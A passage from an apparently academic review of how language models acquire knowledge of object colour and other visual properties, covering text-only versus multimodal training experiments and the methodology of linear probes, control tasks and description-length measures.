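This is direct experimental support for learning from indirect evidence, but it has limits. As van Paridon and colleagues acknowledge, programs of this type rely little on whether two words share a sentence, so the first deletion was unlikely to have much effect. They don't report deleting an equal amount of other text for comparison, so part of the later drop may come from training on less fiction. The chain from yellow to ripeness also depends on text that links bananas with yellow, which is the fact being tested. The experiment can't show how a program would learn that fact without such text.

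Hauptman and colleagues cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) for the finding that recent large language models give objects the colours that sighted people do, but smaller ones sometimes follow raw word frequencies and call bananas green. Blind people don't seem to make that mistake. The difference between large and small models fits the CoDa results for GPT-3 and PaLM, and suggests that a model needs to be fairly large before indirect evidence, or rarer direct statements, can outweigh the more frequent phrase.

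### The geometry of colour words

Language models also learn how colours relate to each other. In the best-known early test, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues examined whether colours that look alike have similar vectors in text-only models such as BERT.

The comparison starts with samples of colour that people have named. Each sample has coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. This gives a position for "red", "orange" and every other colour word. The researchers then took the vectors for the same words from the language models. The two sets of coordinates can't be compared directly because they have different numbers of dimensions. But we can calculate the distance between every pair of colours in each space (55 pairs for eleven colour words) and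 check whether ranking the pairs by distance gives a similar order in both. If red is closer to orange than to green in both spaces, that counts towards agreement.

Abdou and colleagues found significant agreement, and a second method, which learned a mapping from one space to the other, supported this. Agreement was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Grammatical usage and collocation, the tendency of some words to appear in fixed combinations such as "red tape", accounted for some of the differences between colours. The vectors therefore partly reflect habits of phrasing, and a match with colour perception need not mean that a model has inferred anything about how colours look. Red and orange could have similar vectors simply because writers use both for sunsets and autumn leaves.

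In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could use such relations. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples of colour names paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that set the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen, and then asked for the names of further codes. Because a model could have memorised such codes from web pages, they also rotated the colour space. This gave every colour name a wrong code but kept the relations between colours intact, with red still next to orange, so a model could still use a sense of how the colours are arranged but not memorised codes. The smaller models struggled. The largest GPT-3 could generalise from the examples to some colours it had not been shown, and it still did better than chance after the rotation.

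Both studies used older models and are now mainly of historical interest. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) examines how newer models divide colours into categories, and attributes these categories to a bias towards efficient compression, roughly a preference for few categories that still tell colours apart well. But a model could know exactly how colours relate to one another and still not know that bananas are yellow. These studies show that text contains indirect evidence about colour, but leave open whether models use it to learn the colours of objects.

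### A test on a language model

Hauptman and colleagues addressed this question more directly by asking 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects are likely to have. They chose thirty pairs of man-made objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting for the other. For example, a book of fairy tales should be colourful to appeal to children, while an instruction manual need not be.

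Blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The blind people's answers also correlated at 0.82 with a separate group's ratings of how useful colour is to each object. Many blind participants explained their answers by citing what the objects' makers wanted to achieve. One said that fairy-tale books are for children and colours attract a child's attention.

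GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the differences within pairs, the correlation was 0.60 with blind people's answers but only 0.23 with sighted people's, which was not significant. GPT-4 and blind people may draw on similar evidence, but the gap between those two correlations could also be due to chance. With only thirty pairs, it is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the correlations as independent.

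The study describes the version of GPT-4 it tested as trained only on text, but this is uncertain because other versions accept images. GPT-4's explanations don't show where its knowledge comes from either. Asked about instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen", although it has presumably never seen one in the ordinary sense. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasons about purposes or has memorised enough text to imitate such reasoning.

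### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Comparing language models with models trained on images provides a broader argument for the inference view. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models get better, their internal vectors become more alike, even if some models learned from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their proposed explanation is that text and pictures both result from the same world, so a model that predicts either well enough ends up capturing the same underlying structure.

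To measure this, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same with each caption. For item $i$, let $N^A_k(i)$ be the $k$ items with the most similar vectors in one model, and $N^B_k(i)$ the $k$ most similar in the other. The alignment of the two models is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

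Suppose the captions closest to one about a banana are about a lemon, a mango and a plantain, while the pictures closest to one of a banana show a lemon, a plantain and a crescent moon. Two of the three neighbours match, so the banana contributes 2/3 to the alignment score. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models.

Even for the best models, however, alignment remained far below its maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open how to interpret such a score. Chance alone would give about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand items, so a low score can be well above chance even when most neighbours don't match. The measure compares only the nearest items, so two models could agree on small groups but arrange those groups quite differently. Two models can also share neighbours because both tend to place things of the same kind close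 together. A caption about a flamingo may be close to one about a heron because both are wading birds, and the pictures may be close because both birds have long legs. The two models would then share a neighbour even if the language model had not learned that flamingos are pink.

*Images of the unseen* learns a direct mapping from word vectors, derived from text, to vectors derived from images. It argues that the text-based vectors must contain some perceptual information for the predicted image vectors to be plausible. Like the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, this supports the idea that language reflects how things look, but it doesn't show which passages a model learns a particular object's colour from.

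### How an inference differs from an association

Suppose that no sentence in a corpus gives the colour of passata, the sieved tomatoes that Italian cooks use for sauces. A text-only model could still work it out:

1. Recipes explain that cooks make passata by sieving ripe tomatoes.
2. Gardening guides advise waiting until tomatoes turn red before picking them.
3. Other recipes show that sieving a fruit leaves its colour much the same, for example by warning that strained blackcurrants stain a cloth purple.

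None of these passages is direct evidence about passata. If the model gives each step a probability of 0.9 and the steps are independent, the three-step chain has a probability of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Longer chains quickly become unreliable unless the model gives every step a probability very close to 1 or has several routes to the same answer.

A correct answer wouldn't prove that the model had followed this chain of inference. "Passata" appears in similar contexts to "tomato", and "tomato" often appears near "red", so word association would also suggest red. To distinguish inference from association, we need questions for which they lead to different answers.

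| Question | Repeating statements | Word association | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is passata? | Chance | Red | Red |
| What colour is passata made from tomatoes picked a month too early? | Chance | Red | Green |
| What covers a florb, which is a kind of bird? | Chance | Feathers | Feathers |
| What covers a florb after a cook has plucked it? | Chance | Feathers | Skin |

The second and fourth questions are the useful ones, because neither contains the right answer and the most obvious association is wrong in both. A single success would still prove little, since a model may have seen "unripe" or "plucked" in similar sentences. Success on more unusual combinations is harder to explain by association.

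Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a more general way to distinguish memorisation and table look-up from processing that uses representations, which are internal states that stand for something. In his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For passata, this would mean finding an internal state that carries the information that passata is made of ripe tomatoes. Changing that information from ripe to unripe should then change the colour in the answer, however we word the question. Yetman argues that representations of this kind drive at least some of what language models do, but he takes no position on whether they represent the world or only features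 of text.

Even a model that passes all these tests may not have learned the colours of common objects by inference. Working out a colour when asked is different from retrieving one already stored through training on related text. Training on gardening guides, for instance, could change the parameters in a way that also makes "red" more likely after "passata", with no chain of steps when the model answers. A model that can infer a banana's colour may still just repeat "bananas are yellow" if that statement was common enough in its training text.

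### What the view predicts

If a model infers appearance, it should still know how things look after all direct evidence is removed from its training data. A model retrained without any sentence that gives the colour of bananas should still answer "yellow", as long as the corpus keeps enough recipes, paint catalogues and other text from which the colour follows. If that indirect evidence is removed as well, the model should no longer answer correctly. Deleting passages about ripening tomatoes should also impair its knowledge of what passata looks like more than deleting an equal amount of other text about food.

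If a model infers an object's colour from indirect evidence, training-data attribution should find that its answer has many sources, each with a small influence, and that many of them don't mention both the object and its colour. Having many weak sources wouldn't by itself rule out copying, since thousands of statements that bananas are yellow could produce the same pattern.

The view also predicts that a model will do better on properties that follow from an object's kind, material or purpose than on arbitrary ones, even when writers state both equally rarely. Its mistakes should resemble those of the blind participants, who judged that hippos have fur because most land mammals do. These predictions are easiest to test on small models or rare objects, because a large model's training text probably states that hippos are nearly hairless.

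If removing only the statements about a banana's colour from the training text left a model guessing at the colour, while it could still answer questions about ripening fruit and paint names, that would count clearly against the view. The model would have had indirect evidence available and not used it. The same model might still infer what a spoon is made of, so researchers need to test colour, material, shape and size separately.

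## The view that text leaves a gap which images fill

A corpus may contain no description of how something looks and nothing to infer it from. For example, two worlds could have exactly the same text even though a certain beetle is green in one and brown in the other, as long as nobody in either has written anything that depends on its colour. Training on that text would produce the same model in both worlds, so its answer about the beetle's colour would be wrong in at least one of them.

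In general, let $T$ be the corpus and $P(c\mid T)$ the probability that an object has colour $c$, given everything the corpus says or implies. Averaged over many objects, the accuracy of a text-only model can't exceed

$$A_{\max}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_c P(c\mid T)\right]$$

If the text leaves three colours equally likely for every object, the best possible text-only model will be right a third of the time, however large it is. Photographs can raise this limit because they record an object's colour even when nobody writes about it.

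The argument is sound, but it covers only objects like the beetle. If bananas were blue, recipes and paint catalogues would be different too, so text does contain evidence of their colour. On a more modest version of the view, which extends to everyday objects, text describes their appearance too rarely or too misleadingly for real models to learn it well, and images supply what is missing.

### How a picture could affect an answer given without one

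A question about bananas in general comes without a picture, so a multimodal model's vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, has nothing to process. Pictures can affect the answer only through changes they made to the model's parameters during training.

In a typical setup, the model receives the vectors for a photograph together with its caption, and learns to predict the caption's words. If the caption is "a yellow banana on a plate", the model can use the colour in the picture to predict "yellow" without storing the colour of bananas in general. It may learn the general fact anyway, because the same parameters process pictures and words, but this isn't guaranteed. Defenders of the gap view therefore need to show that training on pictures improves answers to text-only questions, not just that photographs show yellow bananas.

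### ViComTe and CaptionBERT

ViComTe, the test of visual commonsense by Zhang and colleagues, takes its answers on colour, shape and material from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. The researchers counted the labels for each noun and merged similar ones, such as "crimson" and "red". This gave 2,877 noun-colour pairs, 706 noun-shape pairs and 1,423 noun-material pairs. For co-occurrence, they recorded objects that appear together in more than eight scenes. They also built a comparison set from Wikipedia sentences that fit patterns such as "… can be of color …".

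They then compared both sets of colours with the human ratings in CoDa. The average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 64.3 for the image data and 33.4 for Wikipedia. For objects with one usual colour, the most frequent colour in the image data matched people's first choice 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's most frequent colour for penguins is blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

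The labels in Visual Genome are also words, written by people who were looking at a photograph. The comparison shows that people report colours more faithfully when they describe a picture. A text-only model could learn from such descriptions too, so these figures are not evidence that a model needs images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with CaptionBERT, a model with the same design as BERT that they trained from scratch on image captions and questions about images, without the images. They compared it with Oscar, a multimodal model based on BERT whose training data included the same text. If Oscar's advantage over BERT came from the kind of text rather than the images, CaptionBERT should share it. They also trained an ordinary BERT model, which they called Distilled, to match the probabilities that Oscar gave to words in the captions.

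The models date from 2018 to 2022 and are very small by current standards, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. All the questions were text-only, and the scores use the best of several wordings for each object.

| Model | Pictures in training | Colour right (%) | Shape right (%) | Material right (%) | Co-occurrence ($\rho\times100$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 41.8 | 64.3 | 55.3 | 6.1 |
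| CaptionBERT | No | 70.0 | 91.4 | 54.6 | 10.2 |
| Oscar | Yes | 59.8 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 10.1 |
| Distilled | Only through Oscar's probabilities | 57.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 10.4 |

CaptionBERT, which was trained on image captions but no images, beat Oscar by ten points on colour. It also did slightly better on shape and equally well on co-occurrence. For these properties, training on captions was enough to produce the whole advantage over BERT.

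For material, however, CaptionBERT did no better than BERT and scored 20 points below Oscar, perhaps because people who write captions mention that a bus is red but seldom that it is metal. The Distilled model learned from the same captions as CaptionBERT but matched Oscar, which suggests that Oscar's probabilities contained information about materials that the captions lacked. This result is the study's best evidence for the gap view, but it isn't conclusive, because the Distilled model also built on BERT's earlier training and Oscar had learned from more captions than CaptionBERT.

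CaptionBERT's success on colour calls for some caution because one of its three sources, GQA, consists of questions generated from Visual Genome, which also supplied ViComTe's answers. When Zhang and colleagues compared the models with CoDa's human ratings, CaptionBERT still beat BERT, but Oscar matched the ratings more closely than either. They concluded that the kind of text and the pictures both matter.

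Training on images made little difference to accuracy on relative size. On prompts with "larger than", BERT, trained only on text, scored 80.0 percent, and Oscar, trained on text and images, scored 79.5 percent. On prompts with "smaller than", BERT scored 67.1 percent and Oscar 67.7 percent.

Later comparisons often lack a model like CaptionBERT. On two tests of object colour, the multimodal model in *Language Is Not All You Need* scored 76.1 and 73.1 percent, while a text-only model trained on the same text corpora scored 61.4 and 63.4 percent. On relative size, the multimodal model scored 94.2 percent and the text-only model 92.7 percent. But the paper doesn't report results for a model trained on the captions without the pictures. The ViComTe results suggest that such a model might have closed much of the gap in colour.

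### Removing colours from the captions

Controlling what the captions say separates the two influences more cleanly. Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) did this in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, using 4.7 million captions for 2.9 million images. They tested colour knowledge with Memory Colors, a list of 109 things such as tomatoes, elephants and grass. Eleven people chose a colour for each, and the researchers kept only those on which at least eight agreed.

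They then made a second version of the training data by removing every caption that contained both a listed object and a colour word, along with its image. This removed about 6 percent of the captions. A model trained on the rest could still learn from images of yellow bananas, but no caption described them as yellow.

The researchers trained BERT further on only the captions in each version, and trained a multimodal model called CLIP-BERT on both the captions and the images. CLIP-BERT gets its image vectors from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions. The researchers questioned CLIP-BERT with words only, with words and a real picture, and with words and a substitute for a picture. The substitute was a vector that CLIP's text encoder produced from the question, similar to the vectors CLIP produces for images. The researchers compare this to visual imagination.

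| Model and question | All captions (% right) | Captions that could reveal the colour removed (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, words only | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| CLIP-BERT, words only | 74.4 | 54.1 |
| CLIP-BERT, words and substitute for a picture | 87.0 | 73.3 |
| CLIP-BERT, words and real picture | 87.6 | 78.5 |

The first two rows fit the gap view well. Training on images improved answers to questions in words by only 2 points when the captions stated the colours, but by 8 points, or about nine of the 109 objects, when they did not. The effect is modest, since each model's scores varied by 5 to 11 points with the wording of the question.

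The much higher scores in the third row are harder to interpret. CLIP had learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, and Norlund and colleagues could filter only their own captions. CLIP's substitute for a picture of a banana may therefore reflect captions that called bananas yellow.

Before any training on captions, BERT got 25.2 percent right, barely above the 22.9 percent it could get by always giving the most common colour. Training on filtered captions, which never paired the objects with colours, still raised its score to 46.0 percent. The researchers suggest that BERT may have learned from captions that used synonyms for the objects, or that it may already have known some of the colours from its original corpus and needed practice with captions to express them. In either case, the knowledge came from text, and the original test understated what BERT had learned or could learn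 from it.

Hagström and Johansson extended the comparison beyond colour with Visual Property Norms, a set of 6,541 visual features that people listed for everyday things. For example, 29 out of 30 people wrote that a fern is green, and 17 that a cherry has a stalk. Each model ranked 614 possible answers and scored higher the closer it placed people's answers to the top. All the models did better on features that more people mentioned.

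The version of CLIP-BERT that used substitutes for pictures did best on Memory Colors, but most other models beat it on this wider test. CLIP-BERT did best overall when given only words, and a text-only BERT trained on captions and questions about images was almost as good. Hagström and Johansson suggest that text written to contain visual information may be able to replace images. They add that the multimodal models may have been at a disadvantage because most were not designed to work without a picture.

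### Ratings from larger models

The case for a gap in larger models relies mostly on a different kind of test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. Of the four models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text only, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images.

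The ratings used eighteen scales. Seven covered qualities such as how pleasant or how large a thing is, six covered how strongly people experience it through a sense such as sight or taste, and five covered how strongly they experience it through actions with a part of the body. The researchers measured how well individual people's ratings agreed with one another, and a model met this standard if its agreement with individuals was not reliably lower. Models met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. GPT-4 produced all six of the successes on the sense and action scales.

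To find out whether images helped, the researchers calculated how closely each scale was related to sight in people's ratings. The strength of that relationship explained about 70 percent of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclose little about how they trained the models.

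Another of their results suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than images. On the scale for sight, GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals was 1.44 standard deviations below the human standard, and GPT-4's was 0.47 above it. But on the scale for taste, the shortfall shrank even more, from 2.79 to 0.05. Photographs don't show how things taste, so GPT-4's size or its text probably accounts for a good deal of the change. Gemini was trained on images, but its agreement on the scale for sight was still 1.79 standard deviations below the human standard.

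These ratings also measure visual commonsense knowledge only indirectly. A model could misjudge how strongly people experience bananas through sight and still know that bananas are yellow. The size scale comes closest to such knowledge, and on it the text-only GPT-3.5 agreed with individuals better than they agreed with one another. This is consistent with the other studies, where pictures made little or no difference for relative size.

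Part of the gap may come from how models use rating scales. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings for sight had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08), so being able to process images had not given it human-like ratings. They then trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words, without images. On a separate set of 1,572 words, its correlation with people rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales for senses and actions, and the lowest was 0.56, for taste. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words.

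The model must have had a good deal of relevant knowledge to apply what it learned to new words. But the extra training used judgments by people who can see and taste, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text would have been enough. Adding images also doesn't seem to close every gap of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found large and consistent differences between people and 21 recent models in the properties they list for abstract concepts.

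### What models learn from pictures alone

Studies of vision encoders instead test how much a model can learn about objects without text. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained probes to predict 278 attributes of 1,854 things, from "is green" to "grows on trees". The probes used vectors from image-only models, the vision encoders of multimodal models, and language-only models, the largest of which was Gemma with 2 billion parameters.

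The language-only models did only slightly worse than the multimodal vision encoders. They should have done far worse if text left out much of how things look. The image-only models did about as well as the language-only ones, even on attributes that aren't visual. An image-only model has presumably never learned that people eat pears, but a probe can use a pear's resemblance to other fruit to predict that it is edible. This is the reverse of the inference in the previous section, where a model uses an object's kind to predict its appearance.

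The test may favour text somewhat. It uses attributes that people had put into words, and Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which ones apply to each thing, after checking a sample of its answers against people's. The test largely omits differences in appearance that people find hard to describe, where images should have their greatest advantage.

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) investigated colour more directly. A vision encoder can detect yellow in a colour photograph of a banana, so they converted the photographs to greyscale. They also evened out the brightness levels so that a probe couldn't classify objects as white or yellow just because they were light. Their data covered 708 kinds of object, including 50 Pokémon characters, each with one of ten canonical colours.

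They trained the probe on some kinds of object and tested it on others. To predict a banana's colour from a grey picture, a probe trained without bananas had to rely on the banana's resemblance to lemons, daffodils or other yellow things. Always guessing the most common colour, white, would be right 13.98 percent of the time. With vectors from DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without any text, the probe's accuracy rose with model size, from 41.8 percent for the smallest to 48.0 percent for the largest. A check with artificially recoloured photographs confirmed that the conversion to grey had removed the visible colour.

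So a model can learn to associate an object's form with its usual colour from images alone. The same probes reached 71.1 to 80.6 percent on colour photographs, so the association is far from complete. Some of the association may also reflect the object's general kind, since anything that looks like a leaf is probably green.

Chen and colleagues also examined what happens to this information when developers connect a vision encoder to a language model and train the two further. The table gives the share of objects' typical colours that a probe could identify from grey pictures at three points, and the share that the complete model named when asked for them.

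| Multimodal model (original encoder) | Encoder before (%) | Encoder after (%) | Inside the language model (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo (CLIP) | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl (CLIP) | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 25.6 |
| PaliGemma (SigLIP) | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 | 4.1 |

Multimodal training made the colour harder to identify from the encoder's vectors in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, but the colour was almost as easy to identify as before once the vectors reached the language model. PaliGemma's encoder barely changed. Such training can therefore change where a simple probe finds the colour, and a researcher who probed only the encoder might wrongly conclude that the knowledge had disappeared. Relying only on probes could also lead a researcher to overestimate how well a model answers, since PaliGemma named the right colour far less often than a probe on its own vectors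 did.

All of these experiments gave the model a picture of the object. They show that images can supply knowledge of canonical colours, which the gap view requires, but not that the language model can use this knowledge when it is given only text.

### Whether the gap is in the text or in the model

The limit $A_{\max}$ is a property of the corpus, but an experiment measures the accuracy of one model trained on it. That model can fall short of the limit because it is too small, has had too little training or misinterprets the question, so its score is only a lower bound on $A_{\max}$. A high score from one text-only model therefore shows that text leaves little or no gap for the objects tested, but low scores can't prove that there is a gap, however many models are tested.

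Large text-only models have done well on the canonical colours of common objects, as the CoDa results for GPT-3 and PaLM showed. BERT, the text-only model that multimodal models beat on colour, has only about 110 million parameters. *Language Is Not All You Need* also reports scores for the model from *Visually-Augmented Language Modeling*, which retrieves images to help it answer. That model scored 58.6 and 52.7 percent on the two colour tests, lower than the newer text-only model in the same comparison.

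Zhang and colleagues argued that greater size doesn't help, but they tested only two sizes of each model. Their colour results for the larger BERT are identical before and after they optimised its prompts, although the same procedure raised the smaller BERT's score from 11.7 to 47.4 percent. Either the procedure failed for the larger model or the table contains a mistake, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

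The gap also depends on the corpus. CaptionBERT was trained on far less text than BERT but did much better on colour, because its text described pictures. Current web corpora contain many captions and product descriptions, so they may leave a smaller gap than Wikipedia and books do. Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, arguing that such representations can emerge from predicting language alone.

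The modest version of the gap view could still be true. Text may contain the colour of almost every common object but be an inefficient way to learn it, so that a model needs hundreds of billions of words to learn what a few photographs would show. Materials may be better evidence for a gap than colour, because CaptionBERT fell far behind Oscar on them, but no comparably controlled test on large models has settled this.

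### What should happen if images fill the gap

If this view is right, a text-only model should stop improving on some visual properties before it reaches human accuracy, even as its size and corpus grow. The shortfall should be greatest for properties that writers rarely describe and that don't follow from the kind of thing in question, such as the colour of an obscure beetle. It should be small or absent for relative size.

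The view also predicts that a model will do much worse on a banana's colour if all direct evidence about it is removed from the training text, even if the recipes and paint catalogues remain. Adding photographs of bananas whose captions never mention the colour should then restore the model's answers to questions in words. The inference view predicts that the model will still answer "yellow" without the photographs.

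To attribute that recovery to the pictures, researchers would need to train a second model on the same captions alone. They could also train a third on greyscale versions of the photographs. If the model learns colours by seeing them, greyscale pictures should remove most of the improvement on colour but leave most of the improvement on shape. Recolouring the bananas blue in the training photographs should also push the model's answer towards "blue", if the captions don't mention colour.

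## Do probes show more knowledge than word counts contain?

The three views of where a text-only model's visual knowledge comes from differ on three points that experiments can test.

| Disputed point | The model repeats text | The model infers appearance | Text leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know more than word counts contain? | Only what rarer outright statements add | Yes | Little more, unless it also learns from images |
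| Is the text behind an answer concentrated or scattered? | Concentrated in sentences that state the fact | Scattered over many passages, most of which don't state it | No text is enough for the missing facts |
| Does the knowledge outlast the removal of direct evidence? | No | Yes, as long as the indirect evidence remains | No, unless images take its place |

Probes mainly help us judge whether a model knows more than word counts contain, and the answer depends on which counts we mean. Bananas are mostly green according to Paik and colleagues' phrase counts. But we could also count how often "banana" appears near "ripe", "peel", "custard" and every other word. A model could know far more than the phrase counts contain and still know nothing beyond what this larger set contains.

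### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to find out whether a text-only model's vectors contain the canonical colours of objects. We run the model on text that mentions each object and record the vector $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token of the object's name. The model's own parameters stay fixed. We then train the probe, which gives each colour $c$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

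$$p(c\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot h+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, so researchers call the probe linear. If yellow scores 2, green 1 and the other nine basic colours 0, the probability of yellow is about 0.39. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constants $b$ to reduce the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct colour. If yellow is correct in this example, $-\ln p$ is 0.95. We then measure the probe's accuracy on objects left out of training.

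Researchers often prefer such a simple classifier because it can do little more than read out what the vectors already contain. But it can still memorise a lot. Vectors in the text-only model Qwen3-1.7B have 2,048 numbers, so a probe for eleven colours has 22,539 adjustable weights and constants, while CoDa has only 521 objects. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are objects, a linear probe can almost always fit any assignment of colours perfectly, including a random one. Its accuracy on the objects it was trained on is therefore no evidence that the vectors contain knowledge of colour.

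### Why whole objects must be held out

If a probe is tested on new sentences about bananas, its training data also has to exclude all sentences about bananas. If the training data includes "She peeled a banana" and the test data includes "The banana was soft", the two vectors for "banana" will be similar. The probe can learn that vectors of this sort go with the label "yellow", even if they contain no information about colour.

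Chen and colleagues used this design for their probes on pictures. They divided the kinds of object into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They also averaged the probe's probabilities over all pictures of an object, so each object counted once. The same procedure works for a text-only model if sentences replace the pictures.

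If "banana" is a test object, the training data also can't include phrases that contain the word, such as "banana skin". *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026), a study of shape, removed 142 training phrases for this reason, such as "mobile phone" when "phone" was a test word.

Holding out the banana still leaves lemons, mangoes and plantains in the training data, so a probe may predict a banana's colour from what kind of thing it is. Oneata and colleagues found a related problem in their own data, where everything that tastes sweet is food, so a probe that seems to detect sweetness may only detect food. For the text-only model Gemma, probes tended to score higher on attributes whose objects were concentrated in a single category, with a correlation of 0.54. Colour is less closely tied to category than sweetness is, but most leafy vegetables are still green. A colour probe should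 at least beat guessing the most common colour for each kind of object.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard check on memorisation comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, so that "run", for instance, might count as an adjective wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

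$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2 percent of the real types and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored about the same on the real types (97.3 percent) but reached 92.8 percent on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

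Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to contain a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent, against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to identify words.

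*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe's accuracy, but they have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a type of probe that appeared the least selective on a control task, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a model's vectors can't contain random labels. But a vector usually identifies its word, and each word has only one random label, so low selectivity may reflect what the vectors contain as well as what the probe can memorise.

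For colour, holding out whole objects does most of the control task's work. If lemons are randomly "purple" and daffodils randomly "grey", nothing follows about the random colour of bananas, and accuracy on new objects falls to chance. Hewitt and Liang make the same point about words that don't occur in the training data. A control is still useful for measuring what chance amounts to in a particular dataset. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffled the correct answers among the items, trained the probe on them, and averaged the results of ten such runs. For answers that are numbers, it reports how much of the control error disappears:

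$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error}_{\text{real}}}{\text{error}_{\text{control}}}$$

This measure would suit a probe for object size. If the probe's average error were 0.5 size classes with the real sizes and 1.25 with shuffled ones, the proportional reduction in error would be 0.6.

### What description length adds

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to extract the labels from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. For example, two people might both have the vectors for 500 objects, but only one knows the colours and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of eleven equally likely colours takes $\log_2 11$, or about 3.46, bits, so sending all 500 takes about 1,730 bits.

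With a probe, they can proceed in blocks. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ colours at full cost. Both then train the same probe on what they share, use it to encode the next block, train it again on the larger set, and so on. For $n$ objects, $K$ colours and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S=n$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

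where $y$ stands for the colours and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ objects. If training on 50 objects were enough for the probe to give every later object's colour a probability of 0.5, each of the remaining 450 would cost one bit, and the total would be about 623 bits. A probe that needed 400 objects to become equally good would save much less.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished real word types from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's input layer, their probe was more accurate on random types (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but the random types took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Across the ten versions of the probe they tried on this layer, accuracy favoured the random task in eight, while description length favoured the real task in all ten.

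Description length has another advantage for colours. If each object appears only once, every block contains only new objects, so the probe always has to predict the colours of objects it hasn't seen. A short description would be good evidence that the vectors arrange objects partly by colour, but it would not show which text produced that arrangement.

Untrained models provide another baseline. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's parameters above the input layer with random ones, and a probe could still identify 95.7 percent of word types, compared with 97.8 percent for the trained model. A random network evidently preserves much of the information in its input. A completely untrained model should do no better on the colours of new objects than a guess of the most common colour. If it did, the objects' names would probably contain clues to the colours, since "blackberry" and "blackboard"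 may share a token. Subtracting this baseline isolates what training added, but that can include both colours stated in the text and colours inferred from it.

### What a successful banana probe leaves open

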